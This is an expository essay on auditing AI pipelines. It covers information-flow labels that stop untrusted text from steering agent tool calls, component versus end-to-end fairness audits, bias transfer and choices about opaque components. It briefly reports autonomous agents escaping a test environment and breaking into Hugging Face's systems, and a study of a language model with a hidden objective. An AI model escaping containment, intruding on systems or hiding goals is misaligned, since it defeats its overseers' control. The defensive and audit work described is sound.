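FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Anything derived from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, gets their combined label:

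$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol ⊔ means that combined data takes the more restrictive label. Suppose the assistant writes a summary from a web page (untrusted, public) and an applicant's account record (trusted, secret). The summary is untrusted and secret. Before each tool call, a program outside the model compares the label with the bank's policy. It could block the assistant from using the summary to approve a loan, which requires trusted data, or from sending it to an outside address, which requires public data.

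*Flowsh* (2026) describes a rule that uses both kinds of label together. It lets an agent send data to someone who isn't normally allowed to read it, provided that no untrusted data influenced the decision. An officer could then have the agent send a secret record to an outside lawyer, but text on a web page couldn't trigger the same transfer.

If the labels are right and every action goes through the check, untrusted text can't trigger a restricted action, even if it completely misleads the model. This is a stronger assurance than a test, which covers only the cases that somebody tried. But it covers only actions, not whether what the assistant writes is true. An outdated policy document would still have a trusted label, and an untrusted page could still put a wrong figure into an answer that an officer reads. Some systems use more detailed rules, such as requiring an account number to come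 from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on people writing correct and complete rules for each tool.

The labels record what could have influenced a result. Context attribution estimates which inputs actually influenced it, but those estimates aren't reliable enough for security, so a model's output has to take the labels of everything the model received. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns of a "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

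One way to slow this down is to use two models. The first plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while the second processes that text but can't call tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES and a similar design, CaMeL, keep untrusted text away from the planning model this way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the second model call tools, but restricts its calls once it has read untrusted data. Its integrity labels can also name the sources that influenced a piece of data, so an investigator could see that a particular website was among them.

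All these designs prevent some legitimate tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation. If an officer asks the assistant to complete a land registry form according to the registry's website, the assistant has to let outside text direct its actions, which a strict policy would block.

Longer tasks are more likely to bring in restricted data. If each tool call had a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of having none would be 59% after five calls and 12% after twenty. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of tool calls a task needs and also depends on how a system connects its agents, with denser networks losing less. The study measured the loss as the share of tool calls that bring in highly sensitive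 data or run under a high-sensitivity label. Designers can use this measure to compare arrangements, but not to predict how many tasks a bank's assistant would fail to finish.

The bank can still complete some of these tasks by asking an officer to approve a blocked action. For the land registry form, the officer could read the website's instructions and decide whether the assistant should follow them. Deciding whether the assistant should use a long report from an unknown author would take more time and knowledge, and an officer who gets dozens of such requests a day may stop reading them.

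## Auditing components one by one and auditing the whole

A bank that can't explain a component can still have someone test it. A component audit examines one component apart from the system that uses it. For a purchased credit score, the auditor might run the records of 10,000 past borrowers through the vendor's model and compare the scores with what those people later repaid. An end-to-end audit examines the pipeline from raw input to final output. The auditor would run the same records through the vendor's model, the bank's scorecard and its cut-off to see who would get a loan.

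A vendor can arrange a component audit before it has any customers, because the auditor needs only the component and some test inputs, but someone has to guess what inputs future customers will send. An end-to-end audit needs the assembled pipeline and records that link each person's original data to the final decision. The vendor rarely has those records, and the bank can rarely inspect how the score is computed.

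### Access, data and compute

Disputes about audits are mostly about access, since auditors want to look inside a model and its owner wants to keep it secret. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out that auditors also need computing power and data, measured in queries to the model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, gave them different amounts of each resource and measured how well they did.

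| Audit task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | More queries and computing power |
| Detect that a developer has passed off the model's response to another input as its real response | Access to hidden layers |
| Detect lies by a large language model | Access to one hidden layer |

More access didn't always help the auditor with kinds of lie it had not seen in training, but more computing power did. These were simulated audits, mostly of small classifiers, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

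A bank with restricted access to a vendor's score can partly make up for it with extra test cases when checking whether the score treats two groups equally. If pass rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates falls from about 14 percentage points with 100 people per group to about 1.4 with 10,000 per group. Extra test cases are much less useful if the bank suspects the vendor of giving auditors false answers.

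In practice, auditors may get little access of any kind. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Why passing components can make a failing system

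Auditing each component of a pipeline is enough to vouch for the whole only if the tested property survives when the components are combined. Fairness often doesn't, so a system made entirely of components that passed their audits may still be unfair. Component audits are appealing because they resemble the way people build things from standard parts. An electrician who installs approved switches and cable, for example, doesn't repeat the factory's tests.

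Suppose an employer screens job applicants with two filters from different vendors. The experience filter requires five years of unbroken employment, and the certificate filter requires a certificate that takes a year of study. In group A, everyone who meets one requirement also meets the other, because their employers let them study on the job. In group B, people had to leave work to study, so nobody meets both.

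| | Pass the experience filter | Pass the certificate filter | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 applicants) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Group B (100 applicants) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each vendor can truthfully report that its filter passes half of each group, but together the filters pass 50% of group A and 0% of group B.

The vendors' figures don't reveal this because they say nothing about who passed. If one filter passes a share *p* of a group and the other passes a share *q*, the share that passes both can be anything in the range

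$$\max(0,\ p+q-1)\ \le\ \text{share passing both}\ \le\ \min(p,q)$$

With two filters at 50%, the range runs from 0% to 50%, and the two groups are at opposite ends of it. With two filters at 90%, it runs only from 80% to 90%, so the component audits are more informative. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American benchmark for hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign. If two filters each pass the same share of both groups, their separate audits can guarantee this ratio for the whole only if that share is at least five in six, and most hiring filters reject far more than one in six people.

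An auditor could find the problem by running both filters on the same 200 people and recording each person's results. The auditor could also test the certificate filter only on applicants who had passed the experience filter, which would show that it passes all 50 from group A and none of the 50 from group B. But vendors who test their products separately, on their own samples, can't run either test.

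### The general result

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that this kind of failure is not a quirk of one example. They mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. If *D*(*u*,*v*) is how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are their chances of success, then

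$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$$

If two applicants differ by 0.4, a filter that passes one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.5 is just within the limit. If each applicant must pass two such filters, with independent results, their chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.25. The gap of 0.56 exceeds the limit, so the combined system is unfair by the standard that each filter met.

The same can happen when one success is enough, as for students who need a place at any college. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, one student has a 0.5 chance of admission at each of two colleges, and another has a 0.01 chance at each. Their chances of getting at least one place are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap between them grows from 0.49 to 0.73.

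Components with different purposes can also interfere with each other. Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and a recruiter bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. A grocery company that always outbids the recruiter bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, even though the recruiter treated them identically.

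For each of these arrangements, Dwork and Ilvento prove that some set of individually fair components makes an unfair whole, under nearly any measure of how people differ. When applicants must pass several filters with different purposes, the proof also needs a condition on which differences count for the final result. They also identify some combinations that stay fair. For example, if everyone already has at least an even chance of getting into at least one college, adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair. The advertising site could also pick one advertiser at random and run only that advertiser's fair selection, though it would then show fewer advertisements.

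A failed component audit is inconclusive as well. If one filter passes everyone in group A and half of group B, and another passes half of group A and everyone in group B, each looks biased on its own, but together they pass half of each group. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that component tests alone are not a safe basis for judging the whole system fair or unfair.

*From Models to Systems* (2024) describes similar findings by other researchers for equal opportunity, a fairness definition that compares how qualified people from different groups fare. It adds that in a recommender system, the stage that selects candidates may have different aims from the stage that presents them. A fair final ranking can't help someone an earlier stage has removed.

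Some properties combine predictably. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the probability of any output, and the number *ε* sets that limit. If three data releases each have an *ε* of 0.1, their combined *ε* is at most 0.3, even if they were made without coordination. An auditor can therefore add up privacy losses from separate reports, but can't do the same for fairness.

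### Whether upstream properties persist downstream

A builder who downloads a pretrained model often trains it further, so the resulting model differs from the one the auditor examined. Whether the original model's good and bad properties survive depends largely on how much of the model the new training can change.

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias in a model by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and training the model on the result. They then adapted the model to other tasks, using pictures without the square. The adapted models still misclassified test pictures with the square added more often than models whose original training data were clean.

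A simple linear classifier shows why. When it learns from an example *x*ᵢ with the label *y*ᵢ, the gradient that determines the change in its weights *w* is

$$(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i)\,x_i$$

where *σ* turns the classifier's output into a probability. Each change is therefore a multiple of the example itself. If no example contains a yellow square, nothing ever changes the weight that the classifier already gives to yellow squares.

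This suggests a remedy: add the square to the new training data, spread evenly across the classes. That worked when Salman and colleagues let all the model's layers change, but only partly when they froze every layer except the last. Natural biases persisted too. For example, a model that had learned to associate men with old faces still did so after they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women and of young and old people. A builder who downloads an encoder and fits a readable head on its embeddings also keeps the earlier layers frozen, so carefully selecting the head's training data may not be enough to remove the encoder's biases.

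Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion with RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further to recognise occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments. Reducing the bias in its embeddings before this training made little difference. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Bias in the new training data explained most of the variation between occupations, but simply rebalancing the pronouns in those data didn't help either.

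However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that upstream treatment could work. Researchers first trained the encoder on a task with an explicit penalty for bias, then replaced its final layer and trained the whole model on another task. The different treatments may explain the different results, because removing a pattern from word embeddings does not necessarily change how the rest of the network makes decisions. All three studies used models that are small by current standards, so they are better evidence about the mechanisms than about how often today's models pass on a bias.

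Hopkins and colleagues tested how making an upstream model fair affects the models built on it. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, with the background standing in for a protected characteristic such as gender. They varied the type and strength of the fairness penalty upstream, then retrained only the last layer with separate fairness penalties. The downstream models could undo the upstream fairness. But stronger upstream penalties made the downstream models less accurate at a given level of fairness, and the type of fairness chosen upstream mattered more than the type chosen downstream.

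Their theorem describes a similar conflict between two goals. Suppose the maker of the upstream model limited its dependence on gender, and a bank wants its own model to depend little on age. Then

$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5 \ \le\ \|r\|\ \le\ \eta_v\,C_6$$

Here *ε*ₚ and *ε*ᵥ measure how strongly the upstream and downstream models depend on gender, *η*ᵥ measures how strongly the downstream model depends on age, and ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the weights that the bank's model puts on the upstream embeddings. If the bank undoes the upstream restriction, *ε*ᵥ rises and the weights must be large, but strictly limiting dependence on age requires small weights. The bank may therefore be unable to do both. The theorem doesn't quantify this trade-off, because *C*₅ and *C*₆ depend on the particular models.

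An auditor who checked only whether the upstream fairness had survived would miss this effect. It appears only when someone measures accuracy and fairness together on the finished model. So an audit certificate for a base model doesn't carry over to a version that a bank has trained further.

### Effects that cascade

Components that pass their own audits can also cause harm together, because each acts on the others' output. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's classifier flags a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. A formal report is now on file for an employee who had mentioned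 a moment of stress.

An auditor who tested the classifier on the employee's sentence alone might have seen no alarm, and the database returned the correct messages. The mistake came from combining the two components. Neumann and Singh call this a component cascade. They also describe a stakeholder cascade, in which the model's provider, the application's developer and the user each change some settings without seeing the others' changes. Agents make auditing harder because they choose tools while they run, so the pipeline may not exist until someone makes a request. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm.

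Hiring systems often combine products from several vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues from a review of research and law that a CV-reading program may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a ranking algorithm and a cut-off. For instance, a program could read 95% of the details correctly for each of two groups, but make its mistakes in the first group's hobbies and the second group's employment dates. If the ranking uses only the dates, only the second group loses places.

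A law can require an audit without making clear what to audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that it is hard to say what counts as the tool when a system combines a CV reader, a matching algorithm, a ranking and a cut-off. Vendors can also decline to take part by citing trade secrets. The employers with the worst results may be missing from the published audits, since only 5% of covered employers in one study had posted a report, and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios.

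### A real hiring system from end to end

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the system Barcelona's public employment agency uses to match job seekers with employers. The agency's analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, enter them into a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022, across seven stages.

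Men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but outcomes differed among smaller groups. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's rate of being shortlisted was 78.6% of men's, just below the four-fifths benchmark. For women aged 46 to 55, the figure was 77%. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the men's rate, though the data included only 285 of them. No one aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their absence suggests an eligibility rule or a gap in the records, and an auditor who tested only the search platform could easily have missed it.

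These results show that an end-to-end audit can find problems outside the software, but can mislead if the auditor stops at the overall average. They don't establish what caused the disparities, because TalentClue withheld its matching and ranking methods from both the agency and the auditor, nobody recorded which candidates the search had excluded, and the analysts didn't record their search terms or why they chose particular candidates. The data also lacked candidates' skills and work experience, and 24% of records didn't list a gender. The disparities could therefore come from the platform, the analysts, real differences between the candidates or some mixture of these.

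### What component audits are good for

The missing explanation in Barcelona is the best reason to audit components as well. If an end-to-end audit finds that a bank refuses too many young borrowers, the bank still has to work out whether to change its cut-off, correct its scorecard or complain to the vendor, and testing each component narrows down these options.

*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated hiring process run by AI agents. A screening committee of agents votes on each candidate, and an executive committee decides on those who pass. The researchers record the votes and compare groups at each stage as well as at the end. Suppose screening passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the executives then hire half of the remaining As and three-quarters of the remaining Bs. Both groups end up with a hiring rate of 30%. An audit of the outcome alone would find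 no gap, but if the employer replaced the executive committee with one that hired half of the remaining candidates from each group, group B's rate would fall to 20%.

Stage-by-stage testing finds biases that cancel each other out, like the errors in the climate models. It also keeps the components connected, so it avoids the worst weakness of testing them in isolation.

Component audits are also reusable. A hundred banks that buy the same score can share one study of how accurately it predicts default, and each can spend its own money on testing how its scorecard uses the score. The saving grows with the number of possible combinations of components. If a pipeline has five positions and four products are available for each, there are 20 products to audit but 4⁵ = 1,024 different pipelines.

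Sometimes a supplier will permit only a component audit. It may let an auditor examine its model under a confidentiality agreement but refuse to let a customer run thousands of altered applications through it. In Barcelona, by contrast, the auditor could study the agency's records but not the platform. In either case, auditors should limit their conclusions to what they tested. "This score predicts default equally well for men and women in the test data" is a useful finding, but the bank can't conclude that its lending is fair without testing its own decisions.

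### When the component changes or disappears

An audit describes a component as it was on the day of the test. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors continuously update CV readers, retrain algorithms and adjust cut-offs, but that laws requiring annual audits give little guidance on which changes call for a new audit.

Perspective API is a service that scores comments for toxicity. Publishers use its scores in moderation, and researchers have used them to evaluate language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) lists among the service's problems that its operators retrained the underlying model without giving users version numbers. Two people could therefore send the same comments in different years, get different scores and have no way to tell which model had produced them.

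Perspective API's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with migration. A publisher whose moderation rule uses the API's scores will have to find another source, choose a new cut-off and test the combination again. People who rely on the public service will no longer be able to repeat the old audits, either to check the results or to compare the API with its replacement on new comments.

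A user can compare file hashes to check that a downloaded component is the version that was audited, but has to recheck an online service by resubmitting saved test inputs. If an update changes the output for 1% of typical cases, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 95% chance of including an affected case, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The same tests would probably miss an update that affected one case in 10,000, even if all the affected applicants belonged to the same small group.

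Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can hide behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will find. In practice, auditors' access can matter well before testing reaches that limit. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. The team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send queries did not.

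### What US bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors combine several of these methods in their advice on purchased models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They accept that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but say the same principles still apply.

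For a vendor's model, they describe sound practice as follows:

- The bank, or an outside party, validates the model.
- The bank develops an understanding of the model's concept, design, development data and performance.
- It keeps monitoring the model and compares its outputs with what actually happened, to check that it remains accurate and suitable.
- If the model has been customised for the bank, the bank documents, justifies and evaluates the adjustments.

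A bank can do the monitoring itself, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to learn about the design and development data. The agencies also advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, including how the models depend on one another and whether they share data or assumptions. This goes beyond auditing each component separately, though the guidance doesn't prescribe an end-to-end test.

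The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also defines a model narrowly, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It might therefore cover the vendor's score but not the rule that turns the score into a refusal, depending on how the bank chose its cut-off.

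SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies leave banks to work out suitable controls from their own risk management practices. If a bank has a language model rate application letters and enters the rating in a statistical scorecard, SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model.

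## When to accept, limit or replace an opaque component

A bank that has to choose its own controls for an opaque component can accept it as it is, limit its effect on the final decision, or replace it with something readable. The choice depends on whether the bank's reliance is justified, that is, whether it has good enough reasons to expect the right output in the cases where it will use the component. Those reasons needn't include an explanation of the output, just as nurses justifiably rely on thermometers without being able to explain how a thermometer works.

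### Accepting what nobody can explain

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend acceptance for computer simulations, which take far more steps than a person could check. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, someone is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to give true results rather than false ones. They name four sources of evidence for this:

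- Verification checks that the program correctly computes the intended model, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis compares several differently built models to see whether they agree.
- A history of implementations shows where similar methods have worked or failed.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though Durán and Formanek consider it weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

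Users can validate an opaque component without following its calculation. A lender, for example, can compare old credit scores with later repayments, even if the scoring formula is secret.

Each source of evidence must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek describe a simulation of segregated neighbourhoods that places its first residents with a faulty random-number generator. Nobody should trust its results, even if the rest of the program works well. Durán and Formanek call the series of supporting sources a "retrospective reliability chain" and leave open where it ends.

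*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, given good reasons to believe that a human expert has good reasons to believe it. But the chain of appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues reached a given number. If the paper still counts as knowledge, depending on others can't be irrational in itself.

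A lender's chain may end with weaker evidence than this. If the vendor uses a formula that its staff understand, they have reasons for an applicant's score of 33. If the vendor uses a large neural network, its staff know how well the scores predicted default in tests, but nobody has reasons for that particular score.

Hardwig also allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. These reasons matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves. A vendor that profits from a score and forbids customers to test it gives them this kind of reason not to defer.

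### Ariane 5 and the limits of a track record

The main objection to accepting an opaque component is that its past success is evidence only for conditions like those it has already met. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On Ariane 5's different trajectory, a number related to horizontal velocity grew too large for the format the software converted it to, and the unit's computer shut down.

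Engineers had found seven variables at risk of overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, believing that physical limits or a wide safety margin made an overflow impossible. They were wrong about one of the three. A test of the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. The Board presumed that the team had kept it because changing software that worked on Ariane 4 seemed unwise, so the software's good record may have helped keep the fault in place.

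Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, replies that reliability is a tendency to succeed over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a track record. An algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments successfully in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, likewise describes AI systems as typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs.

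Acceptance should therefore be limited to a stated range of uses. A lender that has validated a score on salaried borrowers has no basis yet for using it on the self-employed. The Inquiry Board similarly wanted a mandatory declaration of limitations for every mission-critical device. But users of an opaque component don't know which changes matter. Although anyone can guess that surgical masks will confuse a face-recognition program, a lender can't guess that a secret formula counts phone contracts, so it won't worry when phone companies change their terms.

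A component can also give correct outputs for the wrong reasons. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the model learned to use differences between the collections, such as the space above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that trust requires knowledge, and that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. By that standard, someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. A hospital could test for this shortcut by cropping out the shoulders and rerunning the model, but only if it already suspected that the model was using that part of the image.

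Durán agrees that accuracy isn't enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable because it has no connection to any scientific account of crime.

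This judgement is sound, but it makes the most opaque components harder to accept. The critics could dismiss the network because they knew it used only faces. A lender can't tell whether a secret formula rests on sensible concepts without learning something about its contents. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) names the indispensability of an artifact's internal features as one of three challenges to the theory.

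### Limiting the damage

A user who can't establish that a component is reliable can still control how much depends on it. The simplest way is a cap. Suppose a lender's readable inputs give an applicant *r* points of risk, the bought score gives *s*, and the lender never lets the score count for more than *c* points in either direction:

$$\text{total} = r + \min(c,\ \max(-c,\ s))$$

If the lender refuses anyone above 75 points and sets *c* at 5, the score can decide the outcome only for applicants whose readable inputs give them between 70 and 80 points. The lender can count these people in advance and have an officer review their files.

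The cap also discards information when the score is right. On the credit scorecard, an ExternalRiskEstimate of 33 adds 1.799 points and one of 68 adds 1.017. With a cap of 0.5, both would add 0.5, although the first borrower is a much worse risk according to the model. A cap also doesn't prevent small errors that all go in the same direction. For example, a cap of 5 wouldn't stop a score from adding 4 undeserved points to every young applicant.

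**Second sources.** Ariane 5 carried two measuring units in case one failed, but they had identical hardware and software, and both stopped almost simultaneously. A second source helps only if it tends to fail in different cases from the first. Durán and Formanek describe a better pairing, in which researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other modelled populations on a grid and the movement between them. Agreement between these simulations is better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same program, but both started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions.

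The user also needs a rule for disagreements. If two credit scores disagree about 8% of a lender's 5,000 monthly applicants, officers have 400 extra files to review.

**Fallbacks.** The Ariane software detected its error, but its specification then required the processor to shut down. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. The Board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending best-effort data. A lender could prepare for the loss of a vendor's service by fitting and testing a second scorecard that doesn't use the vendor's score. But a fallback starts only when a person or system notices a failure, and neither can tell from a score of 62 alone that it is wrong.

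### A result that someone can check on the way

Designers can also split an opaque calculation into stages, with an intermediate result that people can check. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) did this for three-dimensional eye scans in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. One neural network turned the scan into several possible maps of the type of tissue at each point. A second network used the maps to estimate the probabilities of diagnoses and referrals. The system matched or exceeded experts.

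A specialist can compare a tissue map with the scan to find tissue that the first network mislabelled. If the map is right but the diagnosis is wrong, the fault lies in the second network. That network is as hard to interpret as the first, and the map doesn't show how it reaches a diagnosis. Splitting the system also let the team adapt it to other types of scanner much more quickly, presumably because a new scanner changes how a scan looks but not what a tissue map means.

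Later designs put the checkable part closer to the decision. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. The network produces a map of the evidence for disease, which the researchers used to draw boxes around suspicious regions. Although the network had learned only from labels for whole images, the boxes typically contained lesions such as small haemorrhages. This is good evidence that the network relies on sensible parts of the image, but it doesn't show how many lesions lie outside the boxes, where a hurried clinician might not look.

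The same idea works for text. If a language model rates an applicant's letter 7 out of 10 for steady income, an officer can only agree or disagree. If the model instead returns "€2,400 a month" and the sentence it came from, the officer can check both in seconds, and the scorecard can use that figure.

An intermediate result has to contain what the later stage needs. If it doesn't, either accuracy falls or leakage occurs. An amount in euros leaves less room for leakage than a continuous score, especially if a person has confirmed it.

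### Replacing it, and what that costs

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, and a simpler one that doesn't match must be wrong in some cases. If the same standard applied to upstream components, the credit scorecard that Rudin helped to build would fail it, because the scorecard relies on the opaque ExternalRiskEstimate.

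For tables of data, replacing a complex model with a readable one can reduce accuracy very little, if at all. The scorecard, for example, did at least as well as the complex models its team tried. But those models also used ExternalRiskEstimate, so the comparison shows only the effect of replacing the last component. To measure the effect of removing the score, a lender would have to fit its best readable model with and without it and compare the two models' errors on the same borrowers.

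For images, how much accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to human-readable concepts depends on whether people can list what matters. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no barely reduced accuracy with the 112 bird concepts, but with the eight broad clothing concepts, models restricted this way were more than 30 percentage points less accurate than a leaky model. Even the restricted models needed an opaque encoder to find the concepts in the picture. The same problem arises with text, where the embeddings made of yes/no answers still came from a black-box embedding.

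In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes two versions of interpretability by design. The strong version uses simple models, while the moderate one typically combines deep learning with parts that people can follow. Grote doubts that the strong version is feasible in medicine but thinks the moderate one does considerably better. One of Grote's examples is a network for mammograms that incorporates radiologists' strategy of reasoning from earlier cases.

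A builder can also use an opaque model only during training. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, write such a procedure as

$$\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \times \mathcal{F} \to \mathcal{E}$$

where 𝒳 stands for the inputs, 𝒴 for the correct answers, ℱ for predictive models that may be opaque and ℰ for interpretable ones. The procedure takes data and a model from ℱ and returns a model from ℰ. For example, a bank could train a large network on past loans, then search for the short scorecard that best reproduces its predictions. Only the scorecard would run when someone applied for a loan, so no vendor could change the result overnight.

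The scorecard may copy the network's faults. If the network underrates young borrowers, the scorecard might do the same by adding risk points for a short credit history. An auditor could see those points and remove them, which would be easier than correcting the fault inside the network.

The loss of accuracy is easier to see with text. A language model could read thousands of old letters and suggest phrases that predict repayment, which a simple program would then count in new letters. The program would give an applicant who wrote "I no longer have a permanent contract" credit for "permanent contract". Anyone could find the cause of that mistake, but a language model reading the letter at decision time would probably not have made it.

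### What should decide between them

The arguments so far suggest four factors: how much the output depends on the component, how much harm an error does, whether anyone can check the output, and whether the component can change unnoticed. A rough calculation connects them:

$$\text{expected harm per decision} = e \times d \times (1-k) \times H$$

The expected harm per decision is *e* × *d* × (1 − *k*) × *H*, where *e* is the chance that the component is wrong, *d* is the chance that its error changes the decision, *k* is the share of those wrong decisions that a check catches in time, and *H* is the harm from each one that gets through. If *e* is 5%, *d* is 20%, nobody checks and a wrong decision costs €10,000, the expected harm is €100. A cap that halves *d* reduces this to €50. Without the cap, a check that catches 80% of the wrong decisions reduces it to €20. Replacing the component changes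 *e* to the new component's error rate, which may be higher. If the component changes without the user noticing, the user's figure for *e* still describes the old version.

To estimate how much a system depends on an opaque component, a user can set the component's output to a typical value and count how many decisions change. To test whether the system needs the component, the user can refit the downstream model without it. If two scores carry the same information, setting one to a typical value may change many decisions, while refitting without it changes hardly any.

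The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one egregious error can justify withdrawing trust from an algorithm even if it barely affects the error rate. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that the user should first rerun the algorithm under similar conditions. If the error recurs, that suggests the original assessment missed something; otherwise it may have been bad luck. NarxCare, an American system that assesses patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Rerunning it on the same records would presumably have flagged her again. The test is therefore useful for diagnosis, but most errors in a fixed scoring formula will recur.

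Smart, James and colleagues argue that reliability can't provide the moral justification that some high-stakes uses require, and that people must build robust human processes around the machine's outputs. So where *H* is large, a low average isn't enough, and someone needs the authority to hear complaints and reverse decisions.

### Four components

The judgements below are reasoning from the four factors, not research findings, and the facts of a particular system could change them.

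| Component | Effect on the output | Harm of an error | Can anyone check one output? | Can it change unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought credit score | Often large | A wrongly refused or unaffordable loan | Not directly | Yes |
| Frozen image encoder | Total | Depends on the task | Not the embedding, but sometimes the final answer | The file can't if someone checks its hash, but the images can |
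| Retrieved medical article | Varies with the question | Possibly the wrong treatment | Yes, if a clinician has time | Yes, unless someone saves a copy |
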